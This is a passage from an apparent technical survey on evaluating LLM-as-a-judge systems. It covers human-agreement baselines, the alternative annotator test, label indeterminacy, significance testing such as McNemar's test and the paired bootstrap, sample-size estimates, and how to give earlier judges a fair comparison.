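In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of first-turn MT-Bench votes without ties, "even higher than the agreement among humans (81%)". Readers could easily take this to mean that GPT-4 judges better than people do.

The paper's appendix explains why the comparison favours GPT-4. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so human–human agreement is 1/3. A judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters, or 2/3. It scores higher only because it picks the majority's choice, while the human figure also includes the dissenting voter. The effect also holds for larger groups. If 80% of people prefer A, two random people agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a judge that picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. A judge that usually picks the majority's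 choice can therefore beat the average person on this measure.

The two percentages also come from different votes. The 81% comes from answer pairs on which at least two people voted. The 85% comes from 859 votes, some on pairs that only one person judged, and leaves out the pairs on which GPT-4 had no stable winner, which are probably harder than average. With ties and reversals kept, GPT-4 agrees with people 66% of the time on both turns, while people agree with each other 63% of the time on the first turn and 67% on the second. Some people were willing to change their vote after seeing GPT-4's verdict. If any changed votes were counted, they raised GPT-4's figure.

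Zheng and colleagues propose a better measure for comparison, the agreement between individual voters and the majority of voters. Without ties, it is 90% on the first turn and 91% on the second, so GPT-4's 85% is lower. The 90% follows almost automatically from the 81% agreement between humans, so it gives little independent support to the 89% ceiling calculated above. When two people disagree about a pair, the paper's rule gives each of them half a point for matching the majority. When three people split two to one, two of the three match it. In both cases, agreement with the majority is exactly halfway between human–human agreement and 100%, and halfway between 81% and 100% is 90.5%. The measure also overstates how well individual voters match the majority, because each voter's own vote counts toward it.

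### Comparing a judge with a person left out of the panel

He and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing each human rater with the median rating of the others. This gives a person the same kind of target as a judge, which researchers usually compare with the median of the whole panel.

When GPT-4 rated how well commit messages explain the reason for a change, whether it outscored the human raters depended on the baseline. Its agreement with the median rating was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, higher than the 0.69 among the six human raters but lower than the 0.78 between a left-out rater and the median of the other five. The best judge from the original study scored below this second baseline overall in all three sets of ratings and on every criterion, although the difference was not statistically significant for code readability.

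Judges look best on items that people dispute. *Beyond correlation* (2024) examined how uncertain human labels affect such comparisons, and He and colleagues extended this work by also scoring a left-out person in the judge's place. On the commit messages with the widest spread of human ratings, GPT-4 scored 0.63 for the reason criterion, compared with 0.40 among people. Its lead was no longer significant when compared with the left-out person, who scored 0.57. The lead almost vanished when one group of three raters identified the disputed messages and another group provided the ratings for comparison.

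For the content of code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still led on disputed items against the fairer baseline, scoring 0.41 to 0.45 while the left-out person scored about zero. He and colleagues then treated one human rater as the judge and used the disagreement between the other two to select the disputed summaries. This human judge led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. The apparent superiority comes from selecting items because certain people disagree on them. Those people will agree poorly on those items, so almost any outsider will look better.

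Stronger models didn't close the gap. On the reason criterion for commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.64, all below GPT-4's 0.75. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models because they used the prompt that had worked best for the older judges. A judge that ranks messages correctly but marks more strictly than people do also gets a lower alpha. There were exceptions, such as code readability, where CodeVisionary, a system in which several AI agents negotiate a score, reached 0.52 against the human baseline of 0.40. This lead was statistically significant in a further check.

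He and colleagues also propose a single score that gives disputed items less weight. For each item, let *C* be the average distance between two people's ratings, *D* the average distance between the judge's rating and people's, and *R* the average distance between a random rating and people's. The weight *w* is *R* − *C*, or zero if that is negative, and

human-ceiling agreement = Σ*w*(*R* − *D*) / Σ*w*(*R* − *C*).

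A random scorer gets 0 and a typical person gets 1. If all five scores are equally common and three people all give an item 5, the item has a weight of 2. If they give it 1, 3 and 5, they disagree more than random ratings would, so the item doesn't count. On the reason criterion, GPT-4 scored 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76. CodeVisionary's 1.13 on readability shows that a judge can score above 1 by staying close to the middle of human opinion, as in the example of the votes A, A and B.

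The comparison that favoured GPT-4 in 2023 is still in use. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* supports its judge by reporting a kappa of 0.51 between the judge and people, compared with 0.41 among the people. The study excluded a fifth annotator, whose labels had almost no correlation with the other annotators' or the judge's. Excluding such an annotator may be justified, but it raises the judge's reported agreement with people.

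### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the idea of leaving one person out into a yes-or-no test of whether a research group could reasonably use the model instead of recruiting another human annotator.

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too.
2. The tester leaves out one person and checks, item by item, how closely that person's label matches the remaining people's labels and how closely the model's label does.
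3. The tester calculates the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model. Items on which they do equally well count towards both shares.
4. A significance test checks whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the money and time that the model saves, so it can be larger when the people are expensive experts.
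5. The tester repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose that out of 100 items, the model is closer to the others on 12, the left-out person is closer on 8, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 92% and the person's is 88%. With a margin of 10 points, the model passes if its share is reliably above 78%, which it is here. A model could also pass with a share slightly below the person's, so passing doesn't show that a model is better than people.

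Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by the average advantage probability, which is the average of the model's shares over all the left-out people. This is the probability that the model does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator. It is more useful than the pass mark for checking a claim that one judge is better than another, because both can pass even when one is clearly better.

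Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. This way of counting is favourable to the judges, because a dataset counts if any one of the combinations passes. A research group that wants to rely on a particular judge still has to test it with the group's own prompt and kind of data.

### The two steps of Judge's Verdict

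*Judge's Verdict* applies a different test to 54 models, using 1,994 answers that three people each scored as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference. The first step removes models that can't tell good answers from bad ones by requiring a correlation of at least 0.80 between a model's scores and the average human score. 36 models passed. But a model that scores every answer 0.3 points too low can still pass, so the second step measures how closely the model's scores agree with the human scores.

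In the second step, the model joins the three people as a fourth rater. The researchers calculate kappa between the model and each person, average the three values, and compare this average with the kappas among the people:

*z* = (model's average kappa − average human kappa) / standard deviation of the human kappas.

A model with *z* between −1 and 1 counts as human-like, and 23 of the 36 models did. Another four scored above 1, which the paper calls "super-consistent". All 27 count as top-tier judges.

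This step compares one rater with one rater, so it doesn't compare a judge's agreement with a pooled label to people's agreement with each other. But a judge that sides with the majority still has an advantage. Mixtral 8x22B, the leading model in the super-consistent group, had an average kappa of 0.813, while the average among people was 0.801. A model that usually gives the middle score could get this small lead without judging better than anyone. The paper says super-consistency might mean either greater reliability or an oversimplified view of complex cases.

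The number of models that pass depends heavily on the cut-off. With the super-consistent models included, 18 pass if *z* has to be within 0.5 of zero, and 33 pass at the conventional limit of 1.96. The standard deviation is also based on only three human kappas, from three people, which is very little data. The printed formula doesn't fully match the results. Qwen2.5-72B has a kappa of 0.785, below the human average of 0.801, but a *z* of +0.14. The paper mentions that the human average changes with the model in the group, but under the formula it would be the same for every model. It is safer to compare the two kappas directly than to rely on the *z* scores.

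### When more than one rating is acceptable

All of these tests treat each person's label as their full opinion. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that a person may find two ratings reasonable, but the form lets them choose only one. They call such tasks indeterminate.

Suppose people are asked whether a comment is toxic. Of these people, 30% consider only "yes" reasonable, 30% consider only "no" reasonable, and 40% would accept either. If that 40% all choose "no", then "no" gets 70% of the votes, even though 70% of the people consider "yes" reasonable. A judge that answers "yes" is marked wrong because it disagrees with the majority label. But it would be a better choice than a judge that answers "no" for a filter meant to remove anything that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic.

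Guerdan and colleagues express this as

***O*** = **F E** ***θ***.

Here ***θ*** describes which sets of answers people would accept after careful thought, **E** adds mistakes, **F** describes how people choose when they accept several answers, and ***O*** is the observed distribution of votes. Different combinations of ***θ*** and **F** can produce the same votes, so researchers can't tell from the votes alone what people find acceptable. The model assumes that everyone makes mistakes at the same rate, which simplifies the mathematics but is unlikely to be true.

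The problem can change which judge a research group selects. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate text from the Civil Comments dataset for toxicity. The judge selected by the usual methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by taking indeterminacy into account. This result comes from one dataset and one property, toxicity, which is especially ambiguous. The problem should be much smaller for pairs with one correct and one incorrect program.

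The remedy is to have raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, or to add an option such as "maybe" and tell them to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are defensible. A tie option in a pairwise test could serve the same purpose, but only if people know that it covers cases where either answer could reasonably win. Zheng and colleagues told their voters to use the tie button sparingly, which probably led some of them to pick a winner in these cases.

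### Predicting how people will disagree

A judge could also predict the distribution of human ratings, for instance that 60% of people will prefer A and 40% B. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains models to do this by penalising the difference between the predicted and actual distributions. Accuracy can't measure how well a judge does this, because a judge that predicts 60% for A and one that predicts 99% both pick A.

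Lyu and colleagues measured the mismatch between judges and humans on 14 sets of ratings, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. The unmodified judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, had an average distance of 0.565 from the human ratings. Lyu and colleagues also tested NAPHA, a method from *Post-hoc Alignment of LLM-Judges to Human Judgment Distribution* (Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues, 2026) that adjusts a judge's output probabilities after the judge produces them. NAPHA reduced the distance to 0.449, or 0.396 in a variant. Their own method, which changes the model's internal activations, reduced it to 0.352, and retraining the model reduced it to 0.338.

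The distance can't fall to zero when only a few people rate each item. If opinion is evenly split between two options, three raters will always divide two to one or three to none, so a judge that correctly predicts an even split would have an average distance of about 0.21. Most of the 14 sets have about three ratings per item, so part of the remaining 0.352 comes from having few raters rather than from the judge's error. This effect is much weaker on ChaosNLI, where 100 people rated each test item, and there the distance fell from 0.371 to 0.198. All the judges in the study were open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models might start closer to the human distribution.

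## Whether a difference between two judges exceeds sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a judge's score depends on which answer pairs are in the test. In the invented example, the new judge's lead of 21 correct verdicts might grow, shrink or disappear on another 350 pairs of the same kind. A significance test estimates how often two equally good judges would show a lead this large by chance. Most papers don't run one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics.

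### The margin of error around one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a judge's measured accuracy and the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of similar pairs. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* independent pairs, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error of the new judge's 70% score is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 350), or 2.4 percentage points, and that of the earlier judge's 64% score is 2.6. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the intervals are 70% ± 4.8 points and 64% ± 5.0 points. Halving these margins requires four times as many pairs.

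The formula fails when a score is close to 100%. A judge that is right on all 20 of 20 pairs gets a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. For single scores, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, which here runs from 84% to 100%.

If each judge had taken the test on its own separate sample of 350 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be

√(2.4² + 2.6²) = 3.5 points.

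Dividing the 6-point lead by 3.5 gives *z* = 1.7. Two equally accurate judges would show a gap at least this large in about 9% of such tests. This percentage is the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%, which requires a *z* above 1.96. By this calculation, the new judge's lead is not significant.

### Comparing the judges item by item

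But the two judges saw the same 350 pairs, and judges tend to fail on the same items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 errors that one of JEV's models made on HealthBench, a medical test set, and found that three LLM judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. When two judges share many errors, an unusually hard sample lowers both scores but affects the gap between them much less.

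The gap depends only on the discordant items, those that exactly one of the two judges gets right. Here are two ways in which the same totals could arise:

| | If the judges err alike | If they err differently |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 203 | 172 |
| Only the new judge right | 42 | 73 |
| Only the earlier judge right | 21 | 52 |
| Both wrong | 84 | 53 |
| Discordant items | 63 | 125 |

Both columns give 245 correct verdicts for the new judge and 224 for the earlier one. McNemar's test tells them apart:

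1. Sort the items into the four groups in the table.
2. Set aside the items that both judges got right or both got wrong, since neither judge gains on them.
3. Let *b* be the number of items that only the new judge got right and *c* the number that only the earlier judge got right. If the judges are equally accurate, each discordant item is like a coin toss between them.
4. Measure how far the split is from even: *z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

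With 63 discordant items, *z* is 21/√63, or 2.6, and the p-value is about 0.8%. With 125, *z* is 21/√125, or 1.9, and the p-value is about 6%. An exact test uses the coin-toss probabilities directly and gives p-values of about 1% and 7%. The exact test's p-values are slightly too large. For small samples, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split.

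The two accuracies alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the new judge is better. Totals of 245 and 224 are compatible with anywhere from 21 to 231 discordant items, so *z* could be anywhere from 4.6 (at 21) to 1.4 (at 231). The lead is significant if there are 113 or fewer discordant items. Treating the judges as independent samples amounts to assuming about 155, the number expected if their errors were unrelated.

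A paper can solve this by printing *b* and *c*. Publishing every verdict is better still, because other researchers can then compare a later judge with this one on the same items. Soumik's *Judging the Judges*, which compares nine ways to reduce bias in five judges, releases the results for each item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a dataset of judge votes.

A lead of fewer than six verdicts can never be significant at the 5% level under the exact test, however many items are tested. Even when there are only five discordant items and all five favour the new judge, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. On 350 pairs, six verdicts are 1.7 percentage points. In the JudgeBench results of Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 in raw agreement by about three verdicts.

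### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test needs a plain right or wrong for each item. It can't handle half points, section averages, kappa or correlations. The paired bootstrap can, because it works by imitating the act of drawing a new sample:

1. For each item, record the new judge's score minus the earlier judge's. With right-or-wrong marks this is +1, 0 or −1.
2. Draw 350 items at random from the 350, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
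3. Calculate the average difference in this artificial sample. For kappa or another statistic that isn't an average over items, calculate it for each judge on the drawn items and subtract.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Resampling must keep the two judges' verdicts on each item together. A program that draws items separately for each judge treats the two sets of verdicts as independent samples. If the judges saw every pair of responses in both orders, the two showings must also stay together, because 350 pairs shown twice are still 350 items.

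In the example, the interval for the lead is about 1.6 to 10.4 points with 63 discordant items and about −0.2 to 12.2 points with 125. These intervals are more informative than a p-value alone. Even with 63 discordant items, the true gain could be under 2 points or over 10.

Two judges may still differ in accuracy when the interval for their difference includes zero. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of three LLM judges' scores was 1.4 points more accurate than the best single judge on one test set, with an interval from −2.8 to 5.1. The panel might therefore be slightly worse than the single judge or a useful 5 points better.

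The bootstrap is unreliable on small samples. Suppose a test has 30 items and only three are discordant, all in the new judge's favour. No artificial sample can show the earlier judge ahead, so the interval can't extend below zero. In simulations with up to 100 items, Arawjo found that no bootstrap method reached 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, meaning that the intervals missed the true difference too often. The recommended alternative is the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one item to *b* and one to *c* before calculating the margin. For the example's 350 pairs, it gives intervals of 1.5 to 10.4 points and −0.3 to 12.2 points, almost the same as the bootstrap, so the choice of method matters little at this size.

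Separate error bars around each judge's score are a poor substitute for any of these methods. In the example, the bars overlap (65–75% and 59–69%), but the lead is significant if only 63 items are discordant.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

The power of a test is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. To detect a true gain *g* with 80% power at the 5% level, when the judges differ on a share *d* of the items, a comparison needs about

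*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / *g*² = 7.85*d* / *g*²

pairs. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The table gives the result for three gains.

| Discordant items | 6-point gain | 3-point gain | 1-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220 pairs | 870 pairs | 7,800 pairs |
| 20% | 440 pairs | 1,700 pairs | 15,700 pairs |
| 36% | 780 pairs | 3,100 pairs | 28,000 pairs |

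By the same formula, if 20% of items are discordant, a comparison on JudgeBench's 350 pairs can detect a gain of about 6.7 points but can easily miss smaller ones. The 16,038 human votes in Frick and colleagues' preference set are enough to detect a gain of 1 point. Wrong labels shrink the measured gain, so detecting it takes more pairs. With the label noise estimated for MT-Bench, a 3-point gain requires about 2,800 pairs instead of 1,700.

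With two options and no ties, the discordant items are the pairs on which the two judges disagree. A research group can therefore run both judges on unlabelled pairs and count the disagreements to work out how many labels to buy.

Low power also inflates the gains that get published. Suppose a new judge is really 3 points better and 20% of the pairs are discordant. With 350 pairs, its measured lead must be at least 4.7 points to reach significance, which happens about a quarter of the time. Every significant result in the new judge's favour therefore overstates its gain by more than half.

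*Our Own Jev* (2026) applies the exact McNemar test to 144 sessions. Both trained judges beat an untrained one on all three questions (p ≤ 0.017). No difference between judges trained from different base models was significant (p ≥ 0.45). The second result is weak evidence that the base models are equally good, because if two judges differ on 20% of the items, a test on 144 sessions can reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

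The sampling error of a comparison can depend on far fewer items than the benchmark contains. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could replace people in finding doubtful items in sets of sentence pairs. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of doubtful items found with the share of flagged items that are doubtful. The best model scored 0.077 below a panel of three people, but only 19 doubtful pairs bore on the comparison. The interval for the difference ran from −0.304 to +0.150, and adding thousands of sound pairs would barely have narrowed it.

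### Pairs that share a prompt

All of these formulas assume the items are independent, but items often aren't, because benchmarks such as RM-Bench and MT-Bench build many comparisons from each question. A judge that misunderstands a question may misjudge every pair built on it.

With *m* pairs per prompt and a correlation *ρ* between results on the same prompt, the variance grows by the factor

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

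For a comparison of two judges, *ρ* is the correlation between the item-by-item differences. Suppose the 350 pairs in the example come from 70 prompts with five pairs each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The factor is then 2.2, so the 350 pairs provide about as much information as 159 independent pairs. The *z* of 2.6 for 63 discordant items falls to 1.8, and the lead is no longer significant.

The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts in the bootstrap, with all their pairs, instead of single pairs. *ReFigBench* (2026) did this for a judge that scores attempts to rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint files. The judge agreed with people on 72.4% of 2,990 clear preferences, and resampling whole source tasks gave an interval of 70.7–74.1%. The simple formula gives 70.8–74.0%, so accounting for clustering hardly changed the interval in this case.

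Dependence between attempts at the same task mattered much more in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (Ni, 2026), where many AI agents attempt the same tasks. Ni wanted to let a judge decide as many cases as possible while keeping its error rate below a fixed limit. A method that treated every attempt as independent handed 98% of the cases to the judge, but the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the resampled sets of tasks. A version that resampled whole tasks controlled the error rate in every condition Ni tested.

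### Repeated runs

A judge may give different verdicts on the same pair in different runs. Suppose the new judge's verdicts on 35 of the 350 pairs are effectively coin tosses. Its total will typically move by about three verdicts, or 0.8 points, between runs. The error from the choice of pairs is much larger, at about 2.4 points.

A paper may run a judge five times and report the spread of the five scores as the error bar, which would be 0.8 points here. That spread shows how stable the score is on these 350 pairs, but it doesn't show how the judge would do on other pairs. Treating the five runs as 1,750 separate items is just as misleading, because the standard error would seem to fall to 1.1 points even though the test has no new items. A tester with several runs should average each item's results and then apply the paired bootstrap to the 350 averages.

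If a judge often gives different verdicts on the same pair, running it a few times can remove noise that would otherwise hide a small gain. More runs would add almost nothing to a test of Qwen 3 8B, which nearly always repeated its verdicts when Norman and colleagues tested it, so the money is better spent on more pairs.

### Many comparisons at once

With a 5% threshold, about one in 20 tests of equally good judges will be significant by chance. Norman and colleagues' 21 judges form 210 pairs, so about ten pairs would differ significantly even if all the judges were equally good.

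The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with a 5% threshold and 40 comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.125%. Holm's version is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/40, the next smallest with 5%/39 and so on, and stops at the first one that is above its threshold.

After Soumik applied Holm's version of the correction, gains of 11.5, 7.5 and 7.3 points from reducing bias remained significant, with p-values of 0.09% or lower. Gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points, with p-values of 0.4% and 1.1%, were significant only before the correction. These smaller gains may be real, but a researcher who tries many combinations of model and method should expect a few results like these by chance.

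Soumik's main practical finding is that, with the best method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the labels 71.0% of the time and the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4 69.5%. The p-value printed beside Flash's score, less than 0.01%, is the same as the one for Flash's gain over its own starting point, and doesn't seem to test its lead over Claude. If both scores come from the study's 400 MT-Bench items, that lead is six verdicts. It would be significant under the exact test only if Claude also got wrong every item that Flash got wrong. The cost result is still useful, since Flash costs about a fifteenth as much and a cheaper judge only has to match an expensive one.

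Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst case, so they can be stricter than necessary when the comparisons share items and judges. Arawjo recommends two alternatives for p-values. Shaffer's procedure excludes logically impossible combinations of results, such as judge C being equal to both A and B when A and B differ. The Romano–Wolf procedure resamples the items to measure how closely the comparisons are related, and Arawjo advises using it only with at least 30 items.

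The same paper demonstrates the risk of informal comparison with eight prompts for a small model that sorts support requests. The task differs from judging, but each answer is marked right or wrong, as in a test of judges. Choosing the top scorer on 20 random items missed the best prompt 43% of the time. Bootstrap intervals didn't help much. Even after a correction for the 28 comparisons between prompts, at least one interval missed the true difference in about 90% of trials. With corrected Bonett–Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of trials, but they almost never identified a winner from so few items.

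### When human labels are scarce

Many groups can't get hundreds of labels. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, for example, worked on judges for old programming languages such as COBOL, where experts are scarce. The 50 to 100 items that suffice for Calderon and colleagues' test are too few for comparing two judges. If 20% of items are discordant, a comparison on 100 items can reliably detect only gaps of about 12.5 points or more.

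Finding out which of two judges is better takes fewer human labels if they are collected only where the judges disagree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) nearly followed this approach. DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same 3,000 model responses and agreed on 91.6% of them. One author labelled all 252 disagreements without seeing the verdicts and sided with DeepSeek about three times out of five. Adding 252 labels from a sample of responses where the judges agreed gave estimated accuracies of 91.4% for DeepSeek and 90.0% for Claude.

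The 1.4-point lead corresponds to about 42 responses, or a split of roughly 147 to 105 among those on which the judges disagreed. McNemar's test then gives a *z* of about 2.6. If the judges had been scored on independent samples of 3,000 responses each, *z* would have been 1.9. The result depends on one person's labels, and responses to the same question may be related.

A shortage of human labels is a worse problem when a tester also needs to know how well people agree. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) checked its judge on 152 human-labelled items, but only 30 of them had labels from two people. On those 30, kappa was 0.395 between the two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the judge. The paper interprets these similar values as a sign of ambiguous labels rather than a faulty judge. But a kappa near 0.40 from 30 items has a margin of error of about ±0.33 if the two labels are equally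 common, so the judge could be clearly better or clearly worse than a second person.

SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-written summary of a paper of the same name, reports that when only 5% of the human labels overlap, testers choose the wrong judge out of ten 65% of the time and make the wrong decision about whether to use a judge 25% of the time. A random pick would be wrong 90% of the time, so the sparse labels help, but not much. A wrong choice may matter little, though, because the second-best judge may be almost as good as the best. The summary recommends an overlap of about 25% for judges that aren't borderline cases. It also advises spreading the shared labels over the most informative groups of items, which can halve the number of good judges rejected by mistake.

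Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, also choose carefully which items people label. The judge under test and several other models first score every item, which is inexpensive. The program measures how closely the judge agrees with the other models across all items, then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one whose agreement is closest to that overall figure. People label only that subset. The idea is that a subset that closely reflects the judge's agreement with other models will probably also reflect its agreement with people.

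Over 15 datasets and four agreement statistics, the method's average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection of items. It needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same precision, and saved up to $1,041.67 on a medical dataset that required experts. But it is designed to estimate the reliability of one judge, and the best subset depends on the judge. Two judges would usually get different subsets, and comparing them would lose the advantage of shared items. A group comparing two judges this way would have to choose one subset for both.

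Another option is to let a language model label everything and have people label a random part. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, does this with prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average over all items using the model's labels + average correction on the items that people labelled.

The correction is the human-based score minus the model-based score. If the model's labels overstate the new judge's score by 2 points, the correction will average −2 points and cancel the error. The package also gives the model's labels less weight when they are poor.

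Let *N*ₗ be the number of human labels, *N* the number of all items and *ρ*² the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. The combined data are then worth about

*N*ₗ / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *N*ₗ/*N*))

human labels. With 50 human labels on 1,000 items and a *ρ*² of 0.4, this is about 81. With a *ρ*² of 0.2 it is about 62, and below that level Arawjo considers the model's labels not worth using. The paper recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, and evalstats gives no corrected results with fewer than 15.

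Skipping the correction is risky even if the model agrees well with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a model with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives in about 37% of the tests instead of the expected 5%. Adding items makes this worse because it shrinks the sampling error but not the model's bias, so even a small bias eventually looks like a significant difference.

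## Giving the earlier judge a fair test

A research group that announces a better judge usually credits a specific change, such as a training method, a prompt or new training data. The scores support that claim only if the earlier judge was tested on the same examples under the same conditions. If the new judge also uses a newer language model, or was given a correct solution that the earlier judge wasn't, its lead combines several effects, and that change may have contributed little.

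People who only want to pick a judge don't need the two judges to share a base model, because a newer one is a real advantage to them even though it isn't evidence for the method. They still need both judges to be scored on the same items by the same rules, because otherwise the two percentages measure different things.

### GPT-4o's two scores on JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues measured 56.6% for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, and Norman and colleagues measured 66.7% in 2026. This ten-point gap is larger than the 6-point gain in the invented example, even though both scores are for GPT-4o.

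Most of the gap probably comes from the order rule. Tan and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as errors, while Norman and colleagues based their score on one showing per pair. Without ties, a judge's expected score on single showings exceeds its both-order accuracy by half its flip rate. GPT-4o-mini allows a rough check, because Norman and colleagues report its flip rate on JudgeBench as 38%. Adding half of that to the 50.0% Tan and colleagues measured gives 69%, close to the 67.6% Norman and colleagues found. They give no flip rate for GPT-4o, but a rate of 20% would explain its whole gap, and the related GPT-4.1 had 18%.

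At least three other conditions differed. Norman and colleagues' score for GPT-4o apparently leaves out some pairs, since no whole number of correct verdicts out of 350 gives 66.7% (233 is 66.6% and 234 is 66.9%). They used a single comparison prompt for all their judges, while Tan and colleagues used the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to answer the question itself before comparing the two answers. "GPT-4o" is also the name of several releases. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave the same prompt to the May and August 2024 releases, which scored 80.7% and 84.5% on LLMBar's misleading pairs.

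A group whose new judge scores 70% on single showings could report a lead of 13 points or 3 points over GPT-4o, depending on which of the two GPT-4o scores it copies.

### Conditions that have to match

Before crediting a gain to the new method, a reader should check that the two judges had the same:

- Test items. Papers use the name JudgeBench both for the 350 pairs built from GPT-4o's answers and for a set of 620 that adds the 270 pairs built from Claude's. GPT-4o scored 2.7 points lower on the added pairs.
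- Rules for order and ties, which probably account for most of the nearly 18 points between GPT-4o-mini's two scores.
- Treatment of unreadable outputs, including the limit on output length. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a judge's score on a subset of JudgeBench fell from 88.3% to 83.7% under a limit of 4,096 tokens, because some outputs never reached a verdict. Its lead over a judge nine times its size was only 0.9 points, so a limit that affects one judge more than the other could reverse the result.
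- Prompt, or at least an equally good one.
- Information, such as a reference answer or a rubric.
- Base model. On JudgeBench, Skywork's judge with 70 billion parameters beats the untrained Llama 3.1 8B by 16.6 points, but the untrained Llama 3.1 70B, from which Skywork made it, accounts for 11.4 of them.
- Computation per verdict. Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort and got 70.6%, 76.6% and 80.9%. Taking the majority of several verdicts also costs more than asking once.

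A tester can keep most of these conditions the same by running both judges through the same program. Choosing a fair prompt is harder, because the same prompt can suit one judge and handicap the other.

### The judge's own prompt or a common one

In *ReIFE*, Liu and colleagues gave the August release of GPT-4o a short prompt that only asks which of two answers is better, then tried the longer prompts used by three popular chatbot rankings. They averaged accuracy over both orders of the two answers. Their last test set, InstruSum, compares summaries written to a specific request.

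| Test set | Short prompt | Arena-Hard prompt | WildBench prompt | AlpacaEval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, ordinary | 97.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
| LLMBar, misleading | 84.5% | 78.8% | 75.5% | 70.2% |
| MT-Bench | 79.8% | 83.2% | 84.0% | 83.7% |
| InstruSum | 81.3% | 75.4% | 73.7% | 76.5% |
| Average | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.2% | 81.1% |

The short prompt is best on three sets and worst on MT-Bench. On LLMBar's misleading pairs, it beats the AlpacaEval prompt by 14 points. Tan and colleagues found the opposite on JudgeBench, where the Arena-Hard prompt beat a bare one by 5.7 points. So a group could test every judge with the same prompt, and the comparison would look fair even if that prompt happened to suit the group's own judge.

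Liu and colleagues tested 25 open models as judges, each with the same 15 protocols. A protocol can be a single prompt or a procedure with several steps, such as a debate between copies of the model. The models' ranking stayed largely the same across protocols. This supports using a common prompt to compare general chatbots as judges, provided that the gap between them is larger than the effect of changing the prompt.

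The protocols were much harder to rank. PRePair, which has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them, had the highest average over the 25 models. But when Liu and colleagues ranked the protocols by their best result with any one model, PRePair came seventh. Weaker models tended to gain more from elaborate protocols. A new protocol tested on one small model may do little for a strong one, so a fair test needs several base models of different strengths.

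Giving every judge the same prompt can be unfair to one that has learned only one format. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested Prometheus, a model trained to grade single answers. It scored 24.6% on one test set when asked to pick the better of two answers, but 54.2% when it graded each answer and the higher grade decided the winner. Using the first figure as the baseline would inflate a new judge's gain by nearly 30 points.

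It is fairest to run a trained judge with the format it was trained on, and a general model with the best of a few prompts, chosen on items outside the test. When the claim concerns the model itself, a second run with the same prompt for every judge is useful because it shows how much of the lead depends on the prompt.

### Trained judges outside their own test sets

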